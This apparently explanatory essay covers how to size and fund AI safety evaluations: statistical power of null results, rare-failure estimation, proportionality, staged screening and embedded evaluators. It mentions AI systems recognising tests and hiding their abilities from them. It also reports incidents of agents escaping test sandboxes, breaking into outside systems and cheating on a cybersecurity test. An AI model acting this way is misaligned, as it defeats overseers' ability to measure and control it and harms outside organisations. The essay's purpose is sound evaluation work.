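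The test's success rate against acceptable systems is just as important. Testers may appear to succeed against almost every system if, for example, they count ordinary chemistry as dangerous advice. If they would succeed against 90% of dangerous systems and 85% of acceptable ones, even five null results together would be slightly weaker evidence than one from the better test. If the two rates were equal, the test couldn't help distinguish dangerous systems from acceptable ones, however high the rates were.

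Finding no false positives among safe items doesn't prove that a test never gives them. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes a newborn who tested positive for a disorder that affects about 1 baby in 250,000, after about 13,000 other babies had tested negative. If the test never gave false positives, she had the disorder. If it gave them at a rate of 1 in 13,000, which the record could not rule out, her chance of having it was 4.9%.

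The developer also needs enough runs to measure both rates. If testers succeed in all of ten attempts against known dangerous systems, the 95% lower bound on their success rate is only 74%. Showing that the rate is at least 90% takes 29 successes in a row, and showing that the rate against acceptable systems is at most 10% takes 29 failures in a row. The developer therefore needs 58 trial runs before the three actual test runs. This is still far fewer than 9,204, and the developer may be able to reuse the trial results for later systems.

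It is harder to tell whether the known dangerous system resembles the ones the developer is worried about. The CDC's 90% figure for the core antibody test was probably too high because it came from patients unlike most infected donors. Similarly, a system that researchers deliberately made dangerous may be easier to detect than one that became dangerous by accident.

According to Kaur, AI developers often build such reference systems but almost never publish how well their tests work on them. In a preliminary review of nine public developer reports, Kaur found only one measure of harm with exact counts of both failures and trials.

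### Prompts that resemble each other

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but evaluators often write many prompts from the same template. If a system refuses one request for a bomb recipe, it will probably refuse a slightly different one too. Survey statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts are worth about 153. The upper bound after a null result rises from about 1 in 174 to roughly 1 in 50. Kaur warns that this adjustment is only approximate, but related prompts always make a null result weaker evidence than the raw count suggests.

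A published result can also be unclear about what counts as a trial. In 2023 Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model had given a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but didn't report how many were harmful. The 4 in 328 is therefore a rate per prompt, although users receive one response at a time.

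### Prompts that differ from real use

When a test finds no failures, that result applies only to prompts like the ones tested. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful requests with 9,089 real user messages and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. This difference is less worrying than it sounds, because most users don't make harmful requests. A comparison with real attempts at misuse would be more relevant, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

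Small changes in the wording of a request can greatly change how often a model gives a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had an AI system reword about 300 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models they were testing. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, would give a harmful answer about once in 8 million attempts when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For the worst of the 25 rewordings, the estimate was 28%. Ordinary sampling can easily check the second figure but not the first, so an evaluator who tried only the original wording would almost certainly have missed the problem.

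Developers can make tests more realistic by using real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to see how well they could forecast a new model's misbehaviour before its release. Real conversations match ordinary use much better than artificial tests do, although the researchers left out conversations with attached files and those from users who had not agreed to share their data. If a particular failure never appeared in 1.3 million independent conversations, that would only show that its rate was below about 1 in 430,000.

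### Systems that recognise a test

An AI system may behave better when it recognises that someone is testing it. Realistic conversations may make tests harder to recognise, which is one reason OpenAI's researchers are interested in them. If a new dangerous system recognises some tests, the tests will catch it less often than the developer's measurements on a known dangerous system suggest, and finding no failures will be weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

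Running more tests doesn't solve this problem. Suppose there is a chance s that a dangerous system would recognise every test and behave exactly like an acceptable one. With the good test described above, n null results then have a likelihood ratio of

s + (1 − s) × (1/9)^n

If s, the probability that a dangerous system would recognise the tests, is 10%, one null result gives a ratio of 0.2 and three give about 0.101, but no number of tests can bring it below 0.1. The same limit applies to 100,000 simple prompts. To reach the threshold of 0.01, the developer would have to be at least 99% sure that a dangerous system wouldn't recognise the tests. For a capable system, the risk of recognition could be a more important limit than the number of trials.

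### Estimating rare failures with fewer trials

Many evaluations take only one answer to each prompt, but AI models usually choose their words partly at random. When Angell and colleagues took the most predictable answer to each of 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

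Sampling on this scale takes too much computation for most purposes, so Angell and colleagues used a method called *importance sampling*. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, and then corrected for the change. For example, suppose 50 of 500 samples from the altered model are harmful, and each of these answers is 1,000 times as likely as it would be from the original model. Each then counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the original model's estimated harm rate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. The researchers estimated rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and generally matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

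Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, used a similar approach to estimate the rates of events as rare as 1 in a billion. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the approach was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling in the settings where they could best check the answer. With 128 samples from the smaller model, 95% of the estimates for these events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true rate. That would be accurate enough for many decisions about rare harms, since experts' guesses can differ by far more. But they tested small models on controlled events, such as whether certain words appeared, not on real harms.

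These results suggest that developers with full access to a model need fewer samples than Kaur estimates. Kaur's limits apply to independent trials that record only success or failure, and Kaur says that a method whose required effort grew more slowly as harms became rarer would change them. Importance sampling appears to be such a method, at least for variation in a model's answers to a fixed prompt. It doesn't show how often users will send a dangerous prompt. It can also fail badly if the altered model misbehaves in different ways from the original, because the samples may then contain none of the original's most likely failures. It also relies on another AI model to judge which answers are harmful.

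In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast the risk of harmful answers across many more prompts than they tested. They estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful answer, even if it hasn't yet done so. They then measure how quickly the highest of these probabilities rises as they add prompts, and extend the trend to a much larger number. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their main misuse tests, about a third of the forecasts were too low. The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as the real ones, so it doesn't correct for unrealistic test prompts.

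Testers can also reach a rare event in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, find the prompts that produce, for example, the most extreme 10% of answers, then search near those prompts for more extreme ones. Six such stages reach events with a probability of 1 in a million. The method works without access to a model's internals, and they needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produced extremely long answers. But a formula generates their prompts, and they warn against reading the results as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The method also requires a score that rises gradually towards the harm. Such a score is easy to define for the length of an answer but much harder for something like an attempt to escape human control.

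### Evidence from other sources

Kaur thinks that when a harm is too rare for larger sets of prompts to detect, developers should stop asking for them and rely on other evidence, such as examinations of a model's internal workings, measurements of how much it helps people with dangerous tasks, and expert opinion. Such evidence lowers the prior odds of danger, so fewer trials are needed. For example, if it reduced the odds from even to 1 to 10, the number of trials needed at a loss ratio of 100 would fall from 9,204 to 4,602.

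It is hard to know how much these sources should lower the odds that a system is dangerous, and Kaur hasn't calculated this for any of them. As with other tests, the value of finding nothing alarming inside a model depends on how often researchers would find something in a dangerous one. A developer also can't simply multiply the likelihood ratios from several sources, because one weakness may affect all of them. For example, a system that recognises tests could mislead both the people who send it prompts and the people who measure how much it helps with dangerous tasks. Examining a system's internal workings may be worth more than another set of prompts if the system can't disguise them as easily as its answers, but researchers would have to check this on systems known to be dangerous.

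## Setting the evaluation budget for an AI system

The 9,204 trials in Kaur's example would cost about $9,000 at $1 each and $4.6 million at $500 each. A developer has little reason not to run them at the lower price, but at the higher price it has to consider whether the evidence is worth the money and whether another evaluation could provide it more cheaply.

### What an evaluation costs

Computing is the easiest cost to measure. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), running a model once through SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, costs several hundred dollars, or roughly a dollar per task.

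Longer tasks cost much more. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has models attack *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley) quotes AISI's figure of roughly $85 for an attempt that uses 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026) reports that one such attempt took around ten hours.

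| Type of trial | Cost of one trial | Cost of 9,204 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Short programming task | $1 | $9,204 |
| Long attack on a simulated network | $85 | $782,000 |
| Several hours of an expert's time (assumed cost) | $500 | $4.6 million |

Cost estimates made without billing records can be far too high. Crosley had earlier repeated another writer's estimate of $12,500 per attempt for a more expensive model. At that rate, 9,204 trials would cost $115 million. The estimate was based on the output price for every token, although input tokens cost less.

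Costs also differ widely between benchmarks. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the cheapest benchmark cost an average of $13 per evaluation, and the researchers skipped another evaluation because they expected it to cost about $20,000. Model fees may be only part of the cost. A full run of *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can do AI research, can cost over $300 in fees and about $360 more for hardware.

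Stopping each trial early saves money but makes the test less sensitive. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models 10 to 1,000 times as many tokens as published tests usually allow. Scores rose substantially on several benchmarks, and newer models generally did better with the large budgets, so tests with small fixed budgets may increasingly understate what models can do. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. For the same money, a developer may be able to run only a fifth as many trials at the higher limit. Running fewer, longer trials is worthwhile if the dangerous behaviour appears only in long attempts, because short trials would never reveal it.

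Designing a test also costs money, but checking an existing one for faults can be cheap. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) puts the cost of having an AI system check a 500-task benchmark at $200 to $400, which is well worth paying before spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on trials.

Tests that involve people take longer than automated tests. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 157 people attempted hacking tasks between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI tools. A trial like this measures how much AI helps people, which evaluators can only infer from automated tests, but a developer may release a newer model before the results are ready.

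Even automated tests can cause delay. At ten hours each, 9,204 attempts would take more than ten years if run one after another, or about 38 days if the developer ran 100 at a time.

Outside evaluators may also need access to unreleased models, training records and staff. The developer then has to provide secure equipment, answer questions and protect its trade secrets. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work, according to *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express.

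### Harm caused by testing

Tests of dangerous abilities can hurt people outside the company running them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as an attempt by OpenAI's agents to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic has disclosed that its Claude models reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed, then got into the systems of outside organisations. In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the state's claim that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". ITPro doesn't say how many of them happened during tests.

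The budget for a test should include the expected harm from running it. The test in the earlier product example was worth $33 million, so if it costs $10 million, its net value is $23 million. If an escape during the test would cost $2 billion, a chance of about 1.2% would cancel that value. If an escape would cost $20 million, the test would be worth running even with a 50% chance of one.

Cancelling the test wouldn't necessarily prevent the harm, because a system that escapes from a test might also escape in ordinary use. Improving the isolation is usually a better response. But isolation costs money, and a sealed environment is less realistic and may be easier for a capable model to recognise as a test. A developer may also spend too little on isolation because outsiders bear much of the harm from an escape, which is the same reason it may value a test at zero.

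### How much testing is proportionate?

European Union law requires regulators' measures to be *proportionate*, meaning suitable, necessary and balanced. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to AI evaluations. The two lead authors work at the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, but write in a personal capacity.

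A *suitable* evaluation provides at least a minimum amount of information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues want it to reflect real conditions, follow good measurement practice, and be "sensitive" and "specific", though they use these two words differently from medical statisticians. In their usage, a sensitive evaluation can detect meaningful changes in a model's performance, which a test that every model passes can't do. A specific evaluation measures something closely tied to the risk.

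An evaluation is *necessary* if every less burdensome evaluation is less informative. The burden includes computing, staff time, disruption to the business and access to sensitive parts of the model. If we plot how informative each evaluation is against its burden, the necessary ones form a *frontier*.

*Balancing* means choosing a point on the frontier. Mougan and colleagues would consider how likely and severe the harm is, how confident evaluators are in those estimates, and how large the burden is for the particular developer. They propose starting with cheap tests and moving to more expensive ones if the results are inconclusive or suggest danger.

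Their example is a criminal who uses an AI model to find and exploit unknown flaws in publicly available software. They compare three ways to test for this:

| Evaluation | What the model has to do | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Exploit artificial flaws after being shown the relevant code | Low |
| BountyBench | Work through varied tasks in conditions closer to those of real security experts | Higher, with several systems to set up |
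| CyberGym | Find and exploit flaws in a larger and more diverse set of cases | Apparently the highest |

If a model fails HonestCyberEval even with its strong hints, it is unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Passing is only weak evidence of danger, because criminals don't get these hints. A regulator could require HonestCyberEval at first, and BountyBench or CyberGym only if there were other signs of higher risk. All three can be on the frontier, because each provides some level of information more cheaply than either of the others.

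Mougan and colleagues leave the hardest decisions to regulators, who must judge how realistic an evaluation needs to be, when two evaluations are similar enough to count as equally informative, and how much burden the information justifies. The paper doesn't quantify how informative or burdensome the three cyber evaluations are.

The value of information could supply a common scale, since it measures both the benefit and the burden of an evaluation in money. Suppose a regulator can choose one of three hypothetical evaluations:

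| Evaluation | Burden | Value of information | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | $0.1 million | $10 million | $9.9 million |
| Realistic | $2 million | $25 million | $23 million |
| Extensive | $12 million | $33 million | $21 million |

The extensive evaluation costs $10 million more than the realistic one but provides only $8 million more in value, so the realistic one is the best choice. But an EU measure fails the balancing step only if its burden clearly outweighs its benefit, and the extensive evaluation's total cost of $12 million is much less than its total value of $33 million. A regulator could therefore meet the legal standard and still require too much testing, which is the same mistake as judging the sixth stool test by its average cost.

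Judgment is still necessary, because experts may disagree by a factor of ten or more about the probability of danger and the cost of harm.

### A cheap screen before an expensive test

Suppose a $0.5 million screen has 98% sensitivity and 60% specificity, and a full test costs $10 million and has 90% sensitivity. The developer runs the full test only if the screen is positive, and releases the system if either result is negative. The system has a 5% chance of being dangerous, so the chance of a positive screen is

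0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 42.9%

The expected cost of testing is $0.5 million + 0.429 × $10 million, or about $4.8 million. This is less than half the cost of running the full test on every system, even though the screen wrongly flags 40% of safe systems.

The disadvantage is that the screen misses 2% of dangerous systems, and the full test would have caught 90% of those. If releasing a dangerous system costs $2 billion, the added misses cost

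0.05 × 0.02 × 0.9 × $2 billion = $1.8 million

The screen therefore saves about $3.4 million overall. This figure does not include the benefit of sparing some safe systems a false positive in the full test.

After a negative screen, the chance that the system is dangerous is about 0.18%. Running the full test would then prevent about $3.2 million of harm on average, so the test isn't worth its $10 million cost.

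If the screen catches fewer than about 94% of dangerous systems, the added misses cost more than the screen saves. To show that it meets this threshold, the developer would need it to catch about 50 known dangerous systems in a row. The screen also stops being worthwhile if the chance of danger is above about 13%, or if releasing a dangerous system would cost more than about $5.8 billion. A developer should therefore be much less willing to rely on a cheap test where a catastrophe is possible.

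These figures assume that the two tests make independent errors. Their errors are probably correlated, because a model that hides its abilities from one test may hide them from the other. Whether the correlation matters depends on how the developer uses the tests. The table compares the staged design with one in which the developer runs both tests on every system and holds back any system that tests positive on either.

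| Do the tests miss the same dangerous systems? | Staged design: cost of the misses added by the screen | Both tests on every system: cost of dangerous systems that pass both |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $2 million | 0 |
| Only by chance | $1.8 million | $0.2 million |
| Full test misses all that the screen misses | 0 | $2 million |

In the staged design, correlated errors make the screen look slightly better, because it misses fewer systems that the full test would have caught. If the developer runs both tests so that each can catch what the other misses, correlated errors can make the remaining harm ten times as large. In that case, the developer should choose tests that work in different ways.

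### Which trials to run

A developer also has to divide its trials among the situations it wants to test. Most benchmarks run every task equally often, which can waste money on tasks where the system never fails or where failures do little harm.

In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) tested a way to choose trials as results come in. They used 824 recorded trials of an AI agent handling 70 airline customer requests, such as booking a flight or changing a passenger's bags. Each request had an *impact score*, from 1 for looking up information to 5 for an action that couldn't be undone. They replayed the records 30 times in different orders to see which failures each method of choosing trials would have found.

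The method, a form of *Thompson sampling*, estimates each request's failure rate and how uncertain that estimate is. It draws a plausible failure rate at random for each request, multiplies it by the impact score, and runs the request with the highest result. Failure rates are very uncertain for requests with few trials, so the method sometimes draws a high rate for one of them and runs it again. Before a request's first trial, the method predicts its failure rate from features such as whether it involves a payment.

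The researchers added up the impact scores of the failures that each method found, and compared the total with the highest that perfect foresight could have achieved:

| Method | After 50 trials | After 700 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Every request equally often | 24.9% | 81.2% |
| Mostly the highest impact score × observed failure rate | 82.1% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling with request features | 86.1% | 99.7% |

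With 50 trials, Thompson sampling had a total about 3.5 times that of equal allocation. Equal allocation used 34% of its trials on requests that never failed in any recorded trial, compared with 2.8% for Thompson sampling. The simple rule in the middle row did almost as well as Thompson sampling, so a developer could get most of the benefit without complicated statistics.

But these failures were common. The paper's cost figures imply that about 40% of trials failed when the trials were spread equally, so the method could quickly learn where to look. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 trials, there is a 95% chance that 50 trials will reveal none. The method would then have no failures to learn from and would mainly follow the impact scores.

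A wrong impact score therefore matters most for rare failures. Suppose a request to look up a booking has a score of 1, but a mistake could reveal where a stalking victim is staying. Even with a guessed failure rate of 100%, its result would be 1 × 100% = 1, so any request with a score of 5 and a guessed failure rate above 20% would rank above it. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a wrong score could make the method neglect serious dangers, and that a request with few trials should be considered unexamined rather than safe.

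The scores also ignore how often users make each request. A moderately harmful failure on a common request may do more total damage than a severe failure on a request that hardly anyone makes. A developer could reduce these problems by multiplying each score by how common the request is and reserving perhaps a fifth of the trials for requests chosen at random.

The total in the table counts repeated failures of the same request, so a higher total doesn't necessarily mean more kinds of failure. A developer also can't use the share of failed trials as an estimate of the harm rate, because the method selects the requests most likely to fail.

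### Who sets the budget

EU law has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate severe, wide-reaching risks since August 2025. Mougan and colleagues describe the law's accompanying Code of Practice as calling for rigorous evaluations that target specific risks and match the model's expected use, with more extensive evaluations required depending on the results of lighter ones. These rules describe the evaluations but don't set a budget, so spending depends on how regulators and developers interpret them. Illinois will require audits from 2028.

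Developers mostly decide for themselves what to test. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on its own models, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of them in the past year.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let *embedded evaluators* work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Later that month, the heads of several leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included independent evaluation but no description of how it should work.

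One argument for embedding evaluators is that testing a finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so a test just before release couldn't have prevented it. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound. A developer that spends its whole evaluation budget just before release leaves risks that arise earlier in development untested.

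The two companies have kept their promises to different degrees. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by mid-October six METR employees had roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risk. Its other evaluators have more limited access, and some need its approval to publish.

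OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce will have six weeks. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it says that its access is not comparable to an employee's and that it can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI controls much of what the assessors see and, in many cases, approves their staff. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

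The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows why an evaluator needs to be able to extend its own budget. According to The Indian Express, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six. They received a more complete set of records only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data, so if they had stopped after two days, they would have based their conclusions on incomplete evidence.

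An evaluation must also be able to change a decision. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if developers don't give much weight to their findings.

### Who pays

Apollo is sending a team of six to OpenAI for four months, which adds up to two years of work for one person. If a year of an evaluator's time costs $400,000, the team costs about $800,000, roughly as much as 9,204 attempts on AISI's cyber range. That is a small amount for a company like OpenAI but a large one for a nonprofit.

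Anthropic is directly paying its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. According to Tom's Guide, Accenture already has a business partnership with Anthropic, which gives it another reason to avoid offending the company.

METR and Transluce avoid part of this conflict. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI, which will cover only Transluce's computing and facilities costs.

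But refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator fully independent, because it still depends on the developer for access. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on Hugging Face, but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. A fund that all large developers had to pay into would reduce the financial conflict, especially if someone other than the developer chose the evaluator. The evaluator would still depend on the developer for access, though, unless it had a legal right to it.

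### Slower releases and smaller firms

Testing can delay systems that would help people. Suppose the $10 million test in the product example delayed a release by 38 days. The test's net value of $23 million would disappear if each day of delay cost more than about $600,000. A day's use of a widely used medical or scientific system could easily be worth more than that.

This is a good reason to test during development, when evaluation doesn't have to delay the release, and to run more trials at once. It is a weaker reason to test less, because a widely used system may also do more harm if it is dangerous. If the possible loss were $20 billion instead of $2 billion, the same delay might be well worth its cost.

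The cost of testing may also favour large firms. A $10 million test is 0.1% of annual revenue for a firm that earns $10 billion, and 10% for one that earns $100 million. *The Price of Progress* (2025) warns that rising costs make independent and academic testing prohibitively expensive, which leaves wealthy companies to produce more of the evidence. Embedded evaluation could make this worse. The Indian Express reports that companies have discussed barring evaluators from working at two AI developers at once, so the largest developers could take up most of the few experienced teams.

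Mougan and colleagues would consider a developer's size when weighing the burden. That is reasonable when a small firm's system is also less capable or has fewer users. But a small firm with a very capable model could cause the same catastrophe as a large one, and would be less able to pay for the damage. Making its tests cheaper is better than excusing it from them. Governments or a shared fund could pay for designing tests and measuring their accuracy, so that every developer could run them for little more than the cost of computing. A small firm with a harmless system might need only the $0.5 million screen.
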